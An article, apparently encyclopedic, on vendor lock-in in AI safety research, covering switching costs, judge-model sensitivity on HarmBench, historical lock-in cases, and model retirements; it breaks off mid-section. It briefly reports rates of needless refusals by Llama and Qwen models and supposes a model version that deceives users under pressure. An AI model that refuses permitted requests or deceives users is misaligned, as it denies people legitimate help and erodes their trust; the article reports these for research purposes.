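# Vendor lock-in and open standards in the infrastructure of AI safety research

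## What vendor lock-in is and where AI safety research depends on vendors

Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs so much that a user stays even when a better option exists. Economists have studied it in banking, telephone service, air travel and, above all, computing. It also affects AI safety research, the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Much of that research uses large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, own the most capable models and keep them on computers they own or license. Researchers use these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's machine. The owner can change the model or its price, refuse requests, or withdraw the model.

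The chips, the testing software and the sites that host models for download also have owners. Researchers can depend less on vendors by using open file formats, models that anyone may download and community-maintained software. How much each of these helps depends on which obstacles to switching it removes.

### Switching costs and the decision to move

A switching cost is the money, time and comparability a user loses by moving to another supplier. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, trace it to investments that a buyer made for one seller and would have to repeat for the next, such as equipment, a working relationship and hours spent learning a product. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, notes that a driver can switch from Ford to GM with little trouble, while a computer user who switches from Windows to Linux may have to convert documents,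 replace applications and learn a new environment. He cites a study in which installing a company-wide system such as SAP cost eleven times the price of the software. Varian reserves the word "lock-in" for cases where changing supplier is almost unthinkable. Farrell and Klemperer use it more loosely and remark that lock-in is seldom absolute. Their usage fits research better, because teams do change models but lose something when they do.

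Some of the loss is a learning cost, which a team incurs only once. After it has written code for two providers' APIs, it can switch between them with little effort. Other costs, which Farrell and Klemperer call transactional, recur with every switch. A team that returns to its old model has to rerun any experiments it did on the other one if it wants the whole series on one model.

When users choose one after another, early choices bind later users and create what Farrell and Klemperer call collective switching costs, which no team can eliminate alone. For example, if every published score on a safety test comes from the same grading model, a team that adopts a better grader can no longer compare its scores with those in earlier papers unless other teams switch too.

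Economists worry about switching costs mainly because of their effect on prices, and the simplest theory is fairly reassuring on this point. In *Switching Costs*, Shapiro and Varian (1998) model internet providers that each pay c a month to serve a customer, who values the inconvenience of changing provider at s. To win the customer, a rival must offer a first-month discount of s. It recovers the discount through later payments, at a monthly price of c + s × r/(1 + r), where r is the monthly interest rate. If the inconvenience is worth $100 and interest is 1% a month, the customer gets $100 off the first month and then pays about 99 cents a month above cost.

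Real markets usually do worse than this, as Farrell and Klemperer explain, but price is probably the lesser problem for research. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) points out that short-term contracts govern the long relationship between a locked-in buyer and a seller unless the seller specifies all future prices and qualities. Researchers are exposed mostly to changes in quality, because the provider can change the model while keeping the price per request the same, or retire the model altogether.

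According to Shapiro and Varian, a customer changes supplier when the present value of switching exceeds that of staying. Interest hardly matters over the months of a research project, so a single team can use a simpler rule. It should switch only if g × m > S, where g is the gain per month, m is the number of months left and S is the switching cost.

A hypothetical team has nine months left on its grant, and switching to a rival provider would save it $2,000 a month, or $18,000 in all. Switching would cost $12,000 in programmers' time to rewrite prompts and the code that reads the answers, plus $9,000 to repeat the baseline runs, because scores from the old and new models are not comparable. The total of $21,000 exceeds the savings, so the team is right to stay with the more expensive provider. It would take ten and a half months to break even, so the same offer would have been worth taking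 at the start of a one-year grant. A request format shared by both providers might remove most of the $12,000 but none of the $9,000. Even if rewriting were free, the team would need four and a half months of savings to cover the new baseline runs.

The rule assumes that the monthly gain is known, which it rarely is. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, warns that API costs may be quite different by the time a project reaches publication. It recommends weighing them against the one-time cost of training a small model to run locally, and reports that one such model classified 37,709 event records in 5.5 minutes on an ordinary MacBook. Classifying conflict events is a narrow task, so the example applies to safety research only where a team needs a model for a similarly narrow task.

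### The model as instrument and as object of study

Whether a team can replace a model depends on how the study uses it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes studies that benchmark a model from studies that use one to label data, judge quality, synthesise findings or stand in for human subjects. The same distinction applies to AI safety research.

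Safety researchers often use models to grade other models' answers or to generate data for tests and training. A team can replace a model it uses this way, but doing so can change its measurements. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) gives some idea of how much. Zhang collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, and had a judge model mark each response as harmful or not. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4-6 as the judge and twelve wordings of its instructions, the share of DeepSeek V3's responses marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Zhang then spread the wordings over three judge models, and average agreement between configurations fell from 0.62 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One judge, GLM-5, marked 14.2% of responses as harmful, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet.

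That last gap overstates the effect of changing judges. GLM-5 received only the third wording in each set, which had already raised the rates when Sonnet used it, so the experiment cannot separate the judge's effect from that of its instructions. Still, a team that changes its judge has to regrade its old answers before comparing results. If it kept those answers, the main expense is the grading. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tests judges on Chinese-language safety questions, gives the general reason for regrading: a judge's score depends on its template and the handling of disputed answers as well as on the model under test.

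Regrading does not help when the missing model is the one being studied. If researchers find that a particular version of Claude deceives users under pressure, the finding is about that version. Running the same test on Meta's Llama produces a separate finding about Llama and does not test the claim about Claude.

Models from the same family are a partial exception. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared generations of the Llama family and of Alibaba's Qwen family on ToxiGen, a test set about toxic language. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of needless refusals rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and unsafe output stayed below 0.12%. Behaviour varied less within families than between them, but with so few generations the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for needless refusals and 0.14 for unsafe output). Another model from the same family may therefore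 be a rough substitute on coarse measures like these, but this does not support substituting one company's model for another's.

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's services or licensed hosts. Some claims about such a model hold even after it is no longer available. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept closed models for existence proofs, since a system that does something once shows that it is possible. They also accept them for research on how deployed products affect people, where the product itself is the object of study. Claims about how a model will behave in the future require a version that does not change.

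The same model can be both a research tool and a subject of study. Claude Sonnet 4-6 was Zhang's main judge and also one of the six models being judged. If it were withdrawn, another model could take over as judge, but researchers could no longer study Claude Sonnet 4-6 itself.

### The layers of the stack

Chips are the lowest layer of the infrastructure. Nvidia designs most of the chips that researchers use to run large models, and it owns CUDA, the software that lets programs use them. Most researchers use CUDA only indirectly, through open-source libraries such as PyTorch that also support other makers' chips. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) worked out what hardware was needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a freely downloadable model. A reduced-precision version needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 without servers, and the original-precision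 version needed about $300,000 worth. Those are early 2025 prices for a very large model, and small models run on a personal computer. A team can rent the hardware, but this adds a cloud company to its list of vendors. Changing chips also makes results somewhat harder to compare, because hardware and software versions can affect a model's behaviour, as Michaelov and colleagues note.

Researchers also depend on vendors for a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output. A closed model's weights stay with the developer or a licensed host. Zhang used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, which gives researchers a second place to buy access to a model that its developer still owns. Others can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take back or alter their copies, though the licence may restrict how they use them.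 Reliance on closed weights varies even within software engineering research. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026), which names lock-in as a risk, counted 84 papers in the industry track of a leading conference and found that 40.5% used commercial models exclusively, against 21.2% in the research track. The count does not cover safety research, where the share may be higher because researchers often need to study the products that the public uses.

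The company that runs a model as a service controls its API, including the request format, the settings users can change, the price of each request and the filters between users and the model. Solaiman and colleagues see a safety benefit in this control, since the provider can identify users and cut off misuse, but they also warn that the provider can change models and versions without notice. *Managing Lock-In* (Varian, 1998) advises buyers to keep a second source of supply. Open-weight models make this possible because several companies can host the same weights.

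A harness is the software that sends prompts to a model during a test, runs tools, keeps context and records results. Control of this layer is more mixed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains the open-source LM Evaluation Harness, and the UK government's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, which is also open source. AI developers build other harnesses for their own use. An open harness can still contain a closed part. HarmBench's requests are public, but repeating Zhang's main analysis exactly requires Anthropic to keep serving one version of Claude.

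Finally, most users download open-weight models from a model hub, a site for publishing and downloading models and datasets. One company, Hugging Face, runs the hub that most researchers use. It also maintains `transformers`, an open-source library that runs many different models through the same code. Both the company and the people who uploaded the files can remove them. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and, if they have the resources, to store a copy.

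### Forms of access

What a researcher can do with a model depends on the access that its owner grants. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers to learn which forms of access they use. In plain words, the main ones are these:

- Text in and text out: the researcher sends a prompt and reads the reply, usually by program and many times over. Bucknall and Trager found this enough for many tests of behaviour.
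- Token probabilities: a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and first computes how likely each candidate is. These numbers let a researcher see how close the model came to a different answer.
- Fine-tuning: further training of an existing model on chosen examples, for instance to find out how easily someone could undo its refusals.
- Activations: the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. Researchers in interpretability, who try to explain why a model behaves as it does, read these numbers and also overwrite them to see what changes.
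- Weights: the trained parameters themselves. Anyone who has them, and enough hardware, can do all of the above.

Researchers can sometimes access a model's activations without having its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service, gives them free access to the internal states of open-weight models it hosts. Bucknall and Trager also count information about a model, such as its training data and how its developer built it, as a form of access. Without this information, researchers can often report what a model does but cannot explain why.

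### What "open" can mean

People use "open" to mean at least four different things, and Solaiman and colleagues note that the field has not even agreed on what "open source" means.

An open standard, such as the web protocol HTTP, is a published specification that anyone may implement and that changes through a process no single supplier controls. A request format that one company publishes and its competitors copy is a de facto standard. Anyone can use it, but the company can still change it at any time. "Open format" is a narrower term, meaning a published way of storing data that any software may read and write. Open-source code has a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and share it. An open-weights model is a trained model that others can download. Michaelov and colleagues also require the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture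 and enough code to run the model.

None of these guarantees another. Baltes and colleagues observe that developers of "open" models often do not disclose the training data and fine-tuning details. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM are among the few models whose developers also publish the training data and training code. A company can release its API client as open source while keeping the model behind it closed. A team that saves a closed model's results in an open format can still read them after the model is withdrawn, but cannot produce new ones. The maintainers of an open-source testing tool may have sole control over its log format, so a new release can break other teams' software even though those teams are free to copy the tool's code.

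## How earlier computing platforms locked in their users, and what loosened them

Computer users depended on a few suppliers long before companies rented out language models. IBM's mainframes, early network protocols, the QWERTY keyboard and the data services of social-media companies all locked in users, though for different reasons. Social-media research is the closest precedent for AI safety research, and the older cases apply only by analogy.

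### IBM System/360

In the early 1960s, IBM's scientific and commercial computers used different instruction sets, so a program written for one line would not run on the other. In April 1964, IBM announced System/360, a single family of mostly compatible machines in a full range of sizes. Customers could move to a bigger IBM computer without rewriting their programs, but they could not take those programs to most rivals' machines.

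IBM also included software, engineering help and training in the price of its hardware. The Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product* describes the free software as an incentive to buy IBM machines. Independent software firms had to compete with a large library of programs that cost IBM's customers nothing. Customers' expectations of future machines also helped IBM. According to the Australian Computer Society's heritage project, IBM took three years to ship its powerful 360/90 after announcing it. A rival, Control Data Corporation, complained that it could not sell a single competing machine in the first 18 months after the announcement.

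Competitors loosened IBM's hold on its customers by copying its equipment. In 1965, Telex began selling tape drives that worked exactly like IBM's. Memorex followed with disk drives in 1968, and other companies later sold whole compatible mainframes. Customers could replace part of an IBM system with a competitor's equipment and keep using the same programs.

Legal pressure loosened IBM's hold on software. Rivals' complaints led to an antitrust suit by the US Justice Department. By the ACS's account, IBM hoped to pre-empt the suit when it decided in December 1968 to sell software separately. It announced this "unbundling" in 1969. According to History of Information's *Unbundling at IBM Gives Rise to the Software and Services Industry*, IBM began to charge for most systems engineering, customer courses and future programs. Once IBM charged separately for software, other firms could compete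 with it.

IBM's unbundling was incomplete. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985), Williams and Grad, who worked at IBM, distinguish software that was priced separately from software that was still bundled. Separate prices also didn't help customers whose programs needed a System/360-compatible machine. Users of Nvidia's CUDA face a similar obstacle. As late as 2010, the European Commission investigated complaints that IBM tied its mainframe operating system to its own hardware. IBM replied that the complainants were acting for Microsoft.

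### TCP/IP and OSI

In the 1970s, computer makers sold their own network protocols, the rules machines use to exchange data. A customer who built a network around one maker's protocols had trouble connecting another maker's machines. Representatives of the computer industry tried to solve this with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a comprehensive set of formal standards. Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, dates the plan to the late 1970s.

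TCP/IP, the set of protocols that now runs the internet, came from a smaller research effort. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn described it in 1973, and by 1987 it ran on ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, and on two networks funded by the National Science Foundation, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). Universities could get it free with BSD Unix, the operating system most of them preferred in the 1980s. OSI's designers wrote the specifications before implementing them. Their protocols were complex and hard to program, and the project took nearly 20 years.

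Working software was only part of TCP/IP's advantage. Chiappa (2013), a network engineer commenting on Russell's history, thinks the history gives too much weight to the standards process and too little to TCP/IP's early start. A larger network is more useful to join, so each new user gave the next one more reason to choose TCP/IP. Public money paid for much of that early growth, so it is impossible to say how far TCP/IP would have spread through free software alone.

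TCP/IP had its own standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), so its success over OSI was not a defeat for standards committees in general, as it is sometimes described. Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group in 1992, recalls that an OSI protocol called CLNP then had a reasonable chance of winning the IETF's selection process. The Internet Architecture Board, a separate body, chose CLNP before the wider community had finished evaluating the candidates, and the community revolted. On this account, engineers objected to how the board decided at least as much as to where the protocol came from. The case therefore shows that formal approval cannot make up for late or missing implementations, but not that a standards body is useless once implementations exist.

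Users still faced switching costs. Leaving TCP/IP today would be extremely expensive, but many suppliers implement it and none of them can withdraw it, so the cost gives no single company power over its users.

### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY layout outlasted every rival even though no company controlled it. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used it to argue that a market can settle on an inferior standard and stay there. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Touch typing then spread, and its teachers based it on the QWERTY layout of Remington's typewriters.

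David gives three reasons why this small lead grew. First, a typewriter was worth more to an office if trained typists could use it. Second, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and each new machine made the layout more attractive to learners. Third, typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could cheaply change their keys. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival designs therefore began to offer QWERTY as an option.

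He compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn holds one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second is 2/3, and if that is red too, the chance on the third is 3/4. In this simple version, early draws strongly affect the final shares, but both colours remain. With strong enough increasing returns, one colour's share approaches 100%, and chance in the early draws can determine which colour it is.

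The urn model shows how a standard can win by luck, but not that QWERTY was worse than the alternatives. For that claim, David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard layout designed by August Dvorak. Faster typing on that layout reportedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence of QWERTY's inferiority. They tracked down the Navy report and described its flaws for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). In the Navy study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak improved by 75%, and 18 given further QWERTY training improved by 28%. But the experimenters measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was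 enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later investigator reported that he had run this one himself.

That investigator, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak. The Dvorak typists then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill and improved more slowly than they did. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the government kept QWERTY in 1956.

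*Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) defends David with figures that Liebowitz and Margolis cite. Three ergonomic studies put Dvorak 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% ahead of QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis call this no clear advantage, but Kay points out that in an ordinary market even a small advantage should let a product displace its rivals unless something blocks it.

Both sides may be partly right. If Dvorak is 5% faster, someone who types 1,000 hours a year saves nearly 50 hours, so recovering 100 hours of retraining would take about two years. An employer could reasonably refuse, especially since a retrained typist might leave. QWERTY would then persist because of switching costs, but the loss from keeping it would be small. Computers have since made changing a keyboard's layout almost free, and few people have done so.

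The dispute bears on any claim that safety researchers are stuck with an inferior model, benchmark or testing tool. Wide use and high switching costs do not establish that any of these is inferior. To establish that, someone has to compare it with the alternative, preferably someone who owns neither.

### The loss of social-media data

Researchers who study social media have depended on company-owned APIs much as safety researchers do. Twitter offered free access to a wide range of data and gave academics more generous access. According to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), these APIs supported many studies, but the platforms could change or end them at will. Facebook restricted its API after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data.

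In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, the company told researchers that it would end free academic access. The old service had supplied about 10 million tweets a month, Dang reported for Reuters that November. The new paid tiers started at $100 a month, which bought 10,000 tweets, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). The highest tier ran from $42,000 to $210,000 a month, Nieman Lab reported.

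At Reuters' request, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil-society researchers that September. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, some with limited ability to collect new data. Most respondents who had cancelled or paused work blamed the API changes. Of all 167 respondents, 104 also worried about legal action, after X had sued a group that published critical reports about it. The coalition recruited through its own members and academic mailing lists, so these counts can't be used to estimate what share of all Twitter research was lost.

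Shared tools failed along with individual projects. Botometer, which a team at Indiana University built to detect automated accounts, was effectively defunct by December 2023 because it could no longer use X's API. Researchers who moved to Reddit or TikTok could still study social media, but not what was happening on X. Safety researchers face the same limit when the closed model they are studying becomes unavailable.

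On 14 August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, and offered the Meta Content Library as a replacement. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) describes a May 2024 survey of CrowdTangle users in which 32 of 36 respondents expected the closure to hinder their work. Eleven had applied for the replacement and four had received access. Respondents said that the replacement restricted downloads and did not let them follow individual accounts of influential public figures. The survey was small and took place before the closure, so it cannot show how many projects ended.

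### Europe's right of access

The European Union has since made some data access a legal duty. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, these companies must give eligible researchers data that is publicly visible on their services. Article 40(4) lets researchers who meet further conditions apply through national regulators for non-public data. Article 40(4) took full effect only in October 2025 (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children.

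X resisted, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to failures over researchers' access. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of the requests it received.

Researchers have also sued for access to platform data. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group, free API access without quotas until 30 June so that it could study the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) note in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue. The ruling confirmed that researchers have an individual right to the data and can claim it where they are based.

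In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise to provide free API access in generous volumes, speed up its vetting and stop its terms of service from barring eligible researchers who collect public data automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that these promises will last. None of the applications to X in one public tracker had led directly to access.

The route to non-public data is newer still. Most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. When the law firm Matheson described the procedure in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* in 2026, the Irish regulator had not yet ordered any of them to release such data. Even a company that cooperates may supply an incomplete record. Stravato Emes cites studies in which research APIs left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed.

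The law now applies directly to AI. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, as Peers (2026) records in *Digital Services Act*. According to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, the Commission used that category because ChatGPT includes search functions and the Act has no category for large AI services. It is uncertain how much this will help safety researchers. Conversations with ChatGPT are mostly private, so the rule on public data may yield little. Article 40 concerns access to data and does not oblige OpenAI to keep an old model available.

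### When openness worked

Openness weakened lock-in when users had a usable alternative, more than one company could supply it, and someone had the power or interest to keep switching possible. TCP/IP met all three conditions because BSD Unix included free code for it, many companies could supply it, and public agencies paid for networks built on it. IBM's customers gained a choice of equipment because competitors stood to profit from making it, and a choice of software partly because the Justice Department threatened IBM. The EU's Data Act, which covers switching between cloud services, is a more recent attempt to use the law to reduce lock-in.

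The QWERTY keyboard shows a limit to how far competition can loosen lock-in. Several companies made rival layouts, and converting a machine was cheap, but neither reduced the time a typist needed to retrain.

Only X could supply its data, so researchers needed a law and a regulator willing to enforce it. Researchers studying a closed model are in the same position unless its owner licenses or releases the model.

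## Model retirement and unannounced changes

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop serving Codex, its model for writing computer code, on 23 March. *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a commentary from the same week, counts 96 computer-science preprints with "Codex" in their abstracts and calls this a likely undercount.

OpenAI advised researchers to move to its GPT-3.5 models, which were worse than Codex in some settings. After protests, it let researchers apply for continued access to Codex, but OpenAI decided whom to admit, and the offer held only "for a limited period of time". *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of retirements, gives two shutdown dates for the main Codex model, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, so some users probably kept access for another nine months.

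If another team reruns a Codex study on GPT-3.5 and gets a different result, the difference may come from the new model or from a mistake in the original paper. Nobody can tell which without access to Codex.

### Notice periods and model lifetimes

OpenAI now gives more warning before it retires a model. As of 3 August 2026, it promised at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models, which it releases for early testing, may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can also retire any model sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

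Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before Anthropic retires a model. An older copy, apparently from late 2024, promised at least six months. Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 got about six months, but the models that Anthropic has scheduled for retirement since August 2025 have had between 60 and 114 days.

Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each model, and so far it has kept to the dates that can be checked. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on its listed date, 5 August 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 a month after theirs. These dates are more useful than the notice period for planning a study, because a team can look them up before choosing a model.

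These dates do not apply to every service that offers a model. Zhang used Claude Sonnet 4-6 through Amazon's Bedrock, which sets its own retirement schedule. Others therefore cannot tell from Anthropic's earliest retirement date for that model, 17 February 2027, how long they will be able to repeat Zhang's analysis in the same way.

Google's *Gemini deprecations* also lists the earliest possible shutdown dates. Google promises to announce exact dates in advance but does not say how far ahead. It can retire preview models quickly. On 30 September 2026, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a third-party log of changes to Google's documentation, recorded that three video previews had been given a shutdown date of 22 October.

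OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and plans to retire it on 11 December 2026, 491 days later. Suppose a team started a study on the day of release, spent four months on experiments and writing, and then waited six months for peer review. It would publish after about 304 days, leaving others about 187 days to repeat the work on the same model. A team with the same timetable that started after 10 February 2026 would publish after GPT-5 had been retired. OpenAI announced the retirement date only on 11 June, so a team that started before then could not have planned around it.

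The table applies the same ten months to other models, with dates from the companies' own lists.

| Model | Released | Retirement | Days available | Days left after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 491 | 187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 16 October 2026 at the earliest (as listed in June 2026) | 486 | 182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 (planned) | 427 | 123 |
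| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 111 | none |

Many safety researchers post preprints before peer review, which would add months to the last column. But few teams start work on the day a model is released, which takes months away.

A vendor may retire its recommended replacement within months. On 17 February 2026, OpenAI retired `chatgpt-4o-latest` and recommended `gpt-5.1-chat-latest`, which it retired on 23 July. A team that followed the recommendation had to switch models twice in about five months, and had to rerun its baselines each time if it wanted a consistent series of results.

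Providers retire tools as well as models. OpenAI plans to close its Evals platform, a service for testing models, on 30 November 2026, and is winding down its fine-tuning service.

### How much published work retirement affects

The largest count of affected papers comes from biomedicine. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed for articles that applied a specific language model to a biomedical task. They used GPT-4o to extract model names from the abstracts, with 96.2% accuracy on the 50 papers that human reviewers checked. They then matched the 50 most common models to the providers' retirement dates. The paper gives the search's end date as March 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another.

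A set of 5,242 articles contained 8,931 mentions of models. In 41.6% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the article appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Only 2.9% of mentions were of models already retired at publication. That share was much higher for Claude Sonnet 3.5, with 57 of the 172 papers that mentioned it appearing after its retirement.

The 41.6% figure includes open-weight models, which Wolfrath and colleagues treated as never retiring. Among commercial models accessed through an API, the share is about 54%. It could rise further because GPT-4o, the second most-cited model, had no retirement date in their data and so added nothing to the total.

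The choice of a two-year cutoff makes the problem look more uniform than it is. Someone who wants to repeat a study of GPT-4 may have had nearly two years, which is ample for many purposes. GPT-5 papers appeared on average 345 days before the planned retirement, or about five months after release. This is much sooner than the ten months assumed above, but slower studies of GPT-5 had not yet come out when the search ended, so the true average time from release to publication is probably longer.

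These shares apply to AI safety only by analogy, because safety researchers may publish faster than medical researchers and may use closed models more or less often. Retirement also does more harm when researchers are studying the model itself, since they cannot substitute a successor.

### What happens when researchers try to repeat the work

Retirement is one of several reasons why published results are hard to reproduce, and often not the main one. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat language-model studies from two leading 2024 software engineering conferences. Of the 85 papers they examined, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of the 18 could be run. Two of the five reproduced in part, and the other three did not reproduce.

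Most of these losses were unrelated to OpenAI. Many research teams had published no code, left out scripts or failed to say which versions of other software they used. Retired models affected at least four of the 18 studies. This was the only main obstacle Angermeir and colleagues identified that was specific to commercial models, and they had no way around it. Most of the experiments in one affected study, on summarising code, used Codex, so Angermeir and colleagues could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5.

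The reruns by Angermeir and colleagues also show why it matters whether a paper names the model version it used. One study had reported that a GPT-4 model translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly into other languages. In 15 reruns, the best result was 56%. Angermeir and colleagues had to pick a version of GPT-4 because the original paper did not specify one. The gap may come from the version, differences in the surrounding software or an error in the original, and there are not enough records to tell which.

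The reproduction study by Angermeir and colleagues will soon have the same problem, because it used `gpt-4-0613` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`, which OpenAI plans to retire on 23 October 2026.

Open-weight models also disappear when researchers rent them from a host. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) examines whether Sarkar could still run his own study, which had ranked eight open models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt. He had measured them through one commercial host between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the host had withdrawn four of the eight. Of the 15 models that the study named, including some he had only tried out, ten were gone.

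This is one researcher's experience with one host, so it is weak evidence of how often hosts withdraw models. But it shows that choosing an open-weight model does not by itself guarantee continued access. Someone with suitable hardware could still run a withdrawn model from a downloaded copy, though not necessarily with the host's settings.

Sarkar could still check much of his analysis because he had saved 293 raw outputs. When he reexamined them, he found mistakes in his methods that summary scores would have hidden.

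### What software projects do when a model goes

Researchers who maintain a testing tool or a long-running experiment have to change their code when a provider retires a model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured how other software projects handle this. He searched GitHub for code changes that moved a project away from a retired model, and matched 5,139 of them to retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To study timing, he used the 3,933 changes that concerned models already shut down.

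Of those, 72% came after the shutdown. But keyword searches also pick up changes that only tidy a list of model names, so two graduate researchers checked a sample of 300 by hand. They judged 62% of the sample to be migrations, and false matches were more common before the shutdown than after. After Kim corrected for this, the estimated share of migrations that came after the shutdown rose to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

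A late change did not always mean that something had broken. Among the genuine late changes in the sample, 40% repaired a working product and 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure. Kim's method also misses projects that ended without recording a change, and it counts projects as late if they stopped using a model in time but cleaned up their code afterwards. The 82% is therefore a rough guide to how projects behave, not the share of applications that failed.

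In about 8% of genuine migrations, the software had hidden the error and returned something that looked like an answer. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If a safety test treats an error from a retired judge model as "no harmful content found", the model under test will seem perfectly safe. Kim did not look for such cases in safety research. Teams can guard against them by making their software stop when a model fails to answer.

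Repairs added a median of 6 lines of code in projects that only sent prompts to the model and 693 in projects with a fine-tuned model, because a fine-tuned model stops working when its base model is retired. These figures don't include any repeated baseline runs. Only 4.5% of the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression test.

Only 8% of migrations that named a new model moved to a different provider, and projects that had suffered a failure were just as likely to move as the others. Another 16% added a second provider. Kim's data suggest lock-in but cannot establish it. Some projects may have stayed because leaving was expensive, and others because the recommended replacement was cheap, familiar and good enough.

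### Changes behind an unchanged name

Retiring a model at least causes an error that someone can notice, but a provider can also change the model served under the same name while requests continue to succeed. Sarkar acknowledges that he could not prove which weights had produced the responses he received, and that he could not have told an unannounced change from the ordinary randomness of model outputs.

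Providers sometimes announce model changes in advance. From 3 December 2026, Google will answer requests for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with version 1.2, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A team that misses the notice and keeps requesting version 1.1 will record its results under the wrong version number.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of unannounced model changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy on whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

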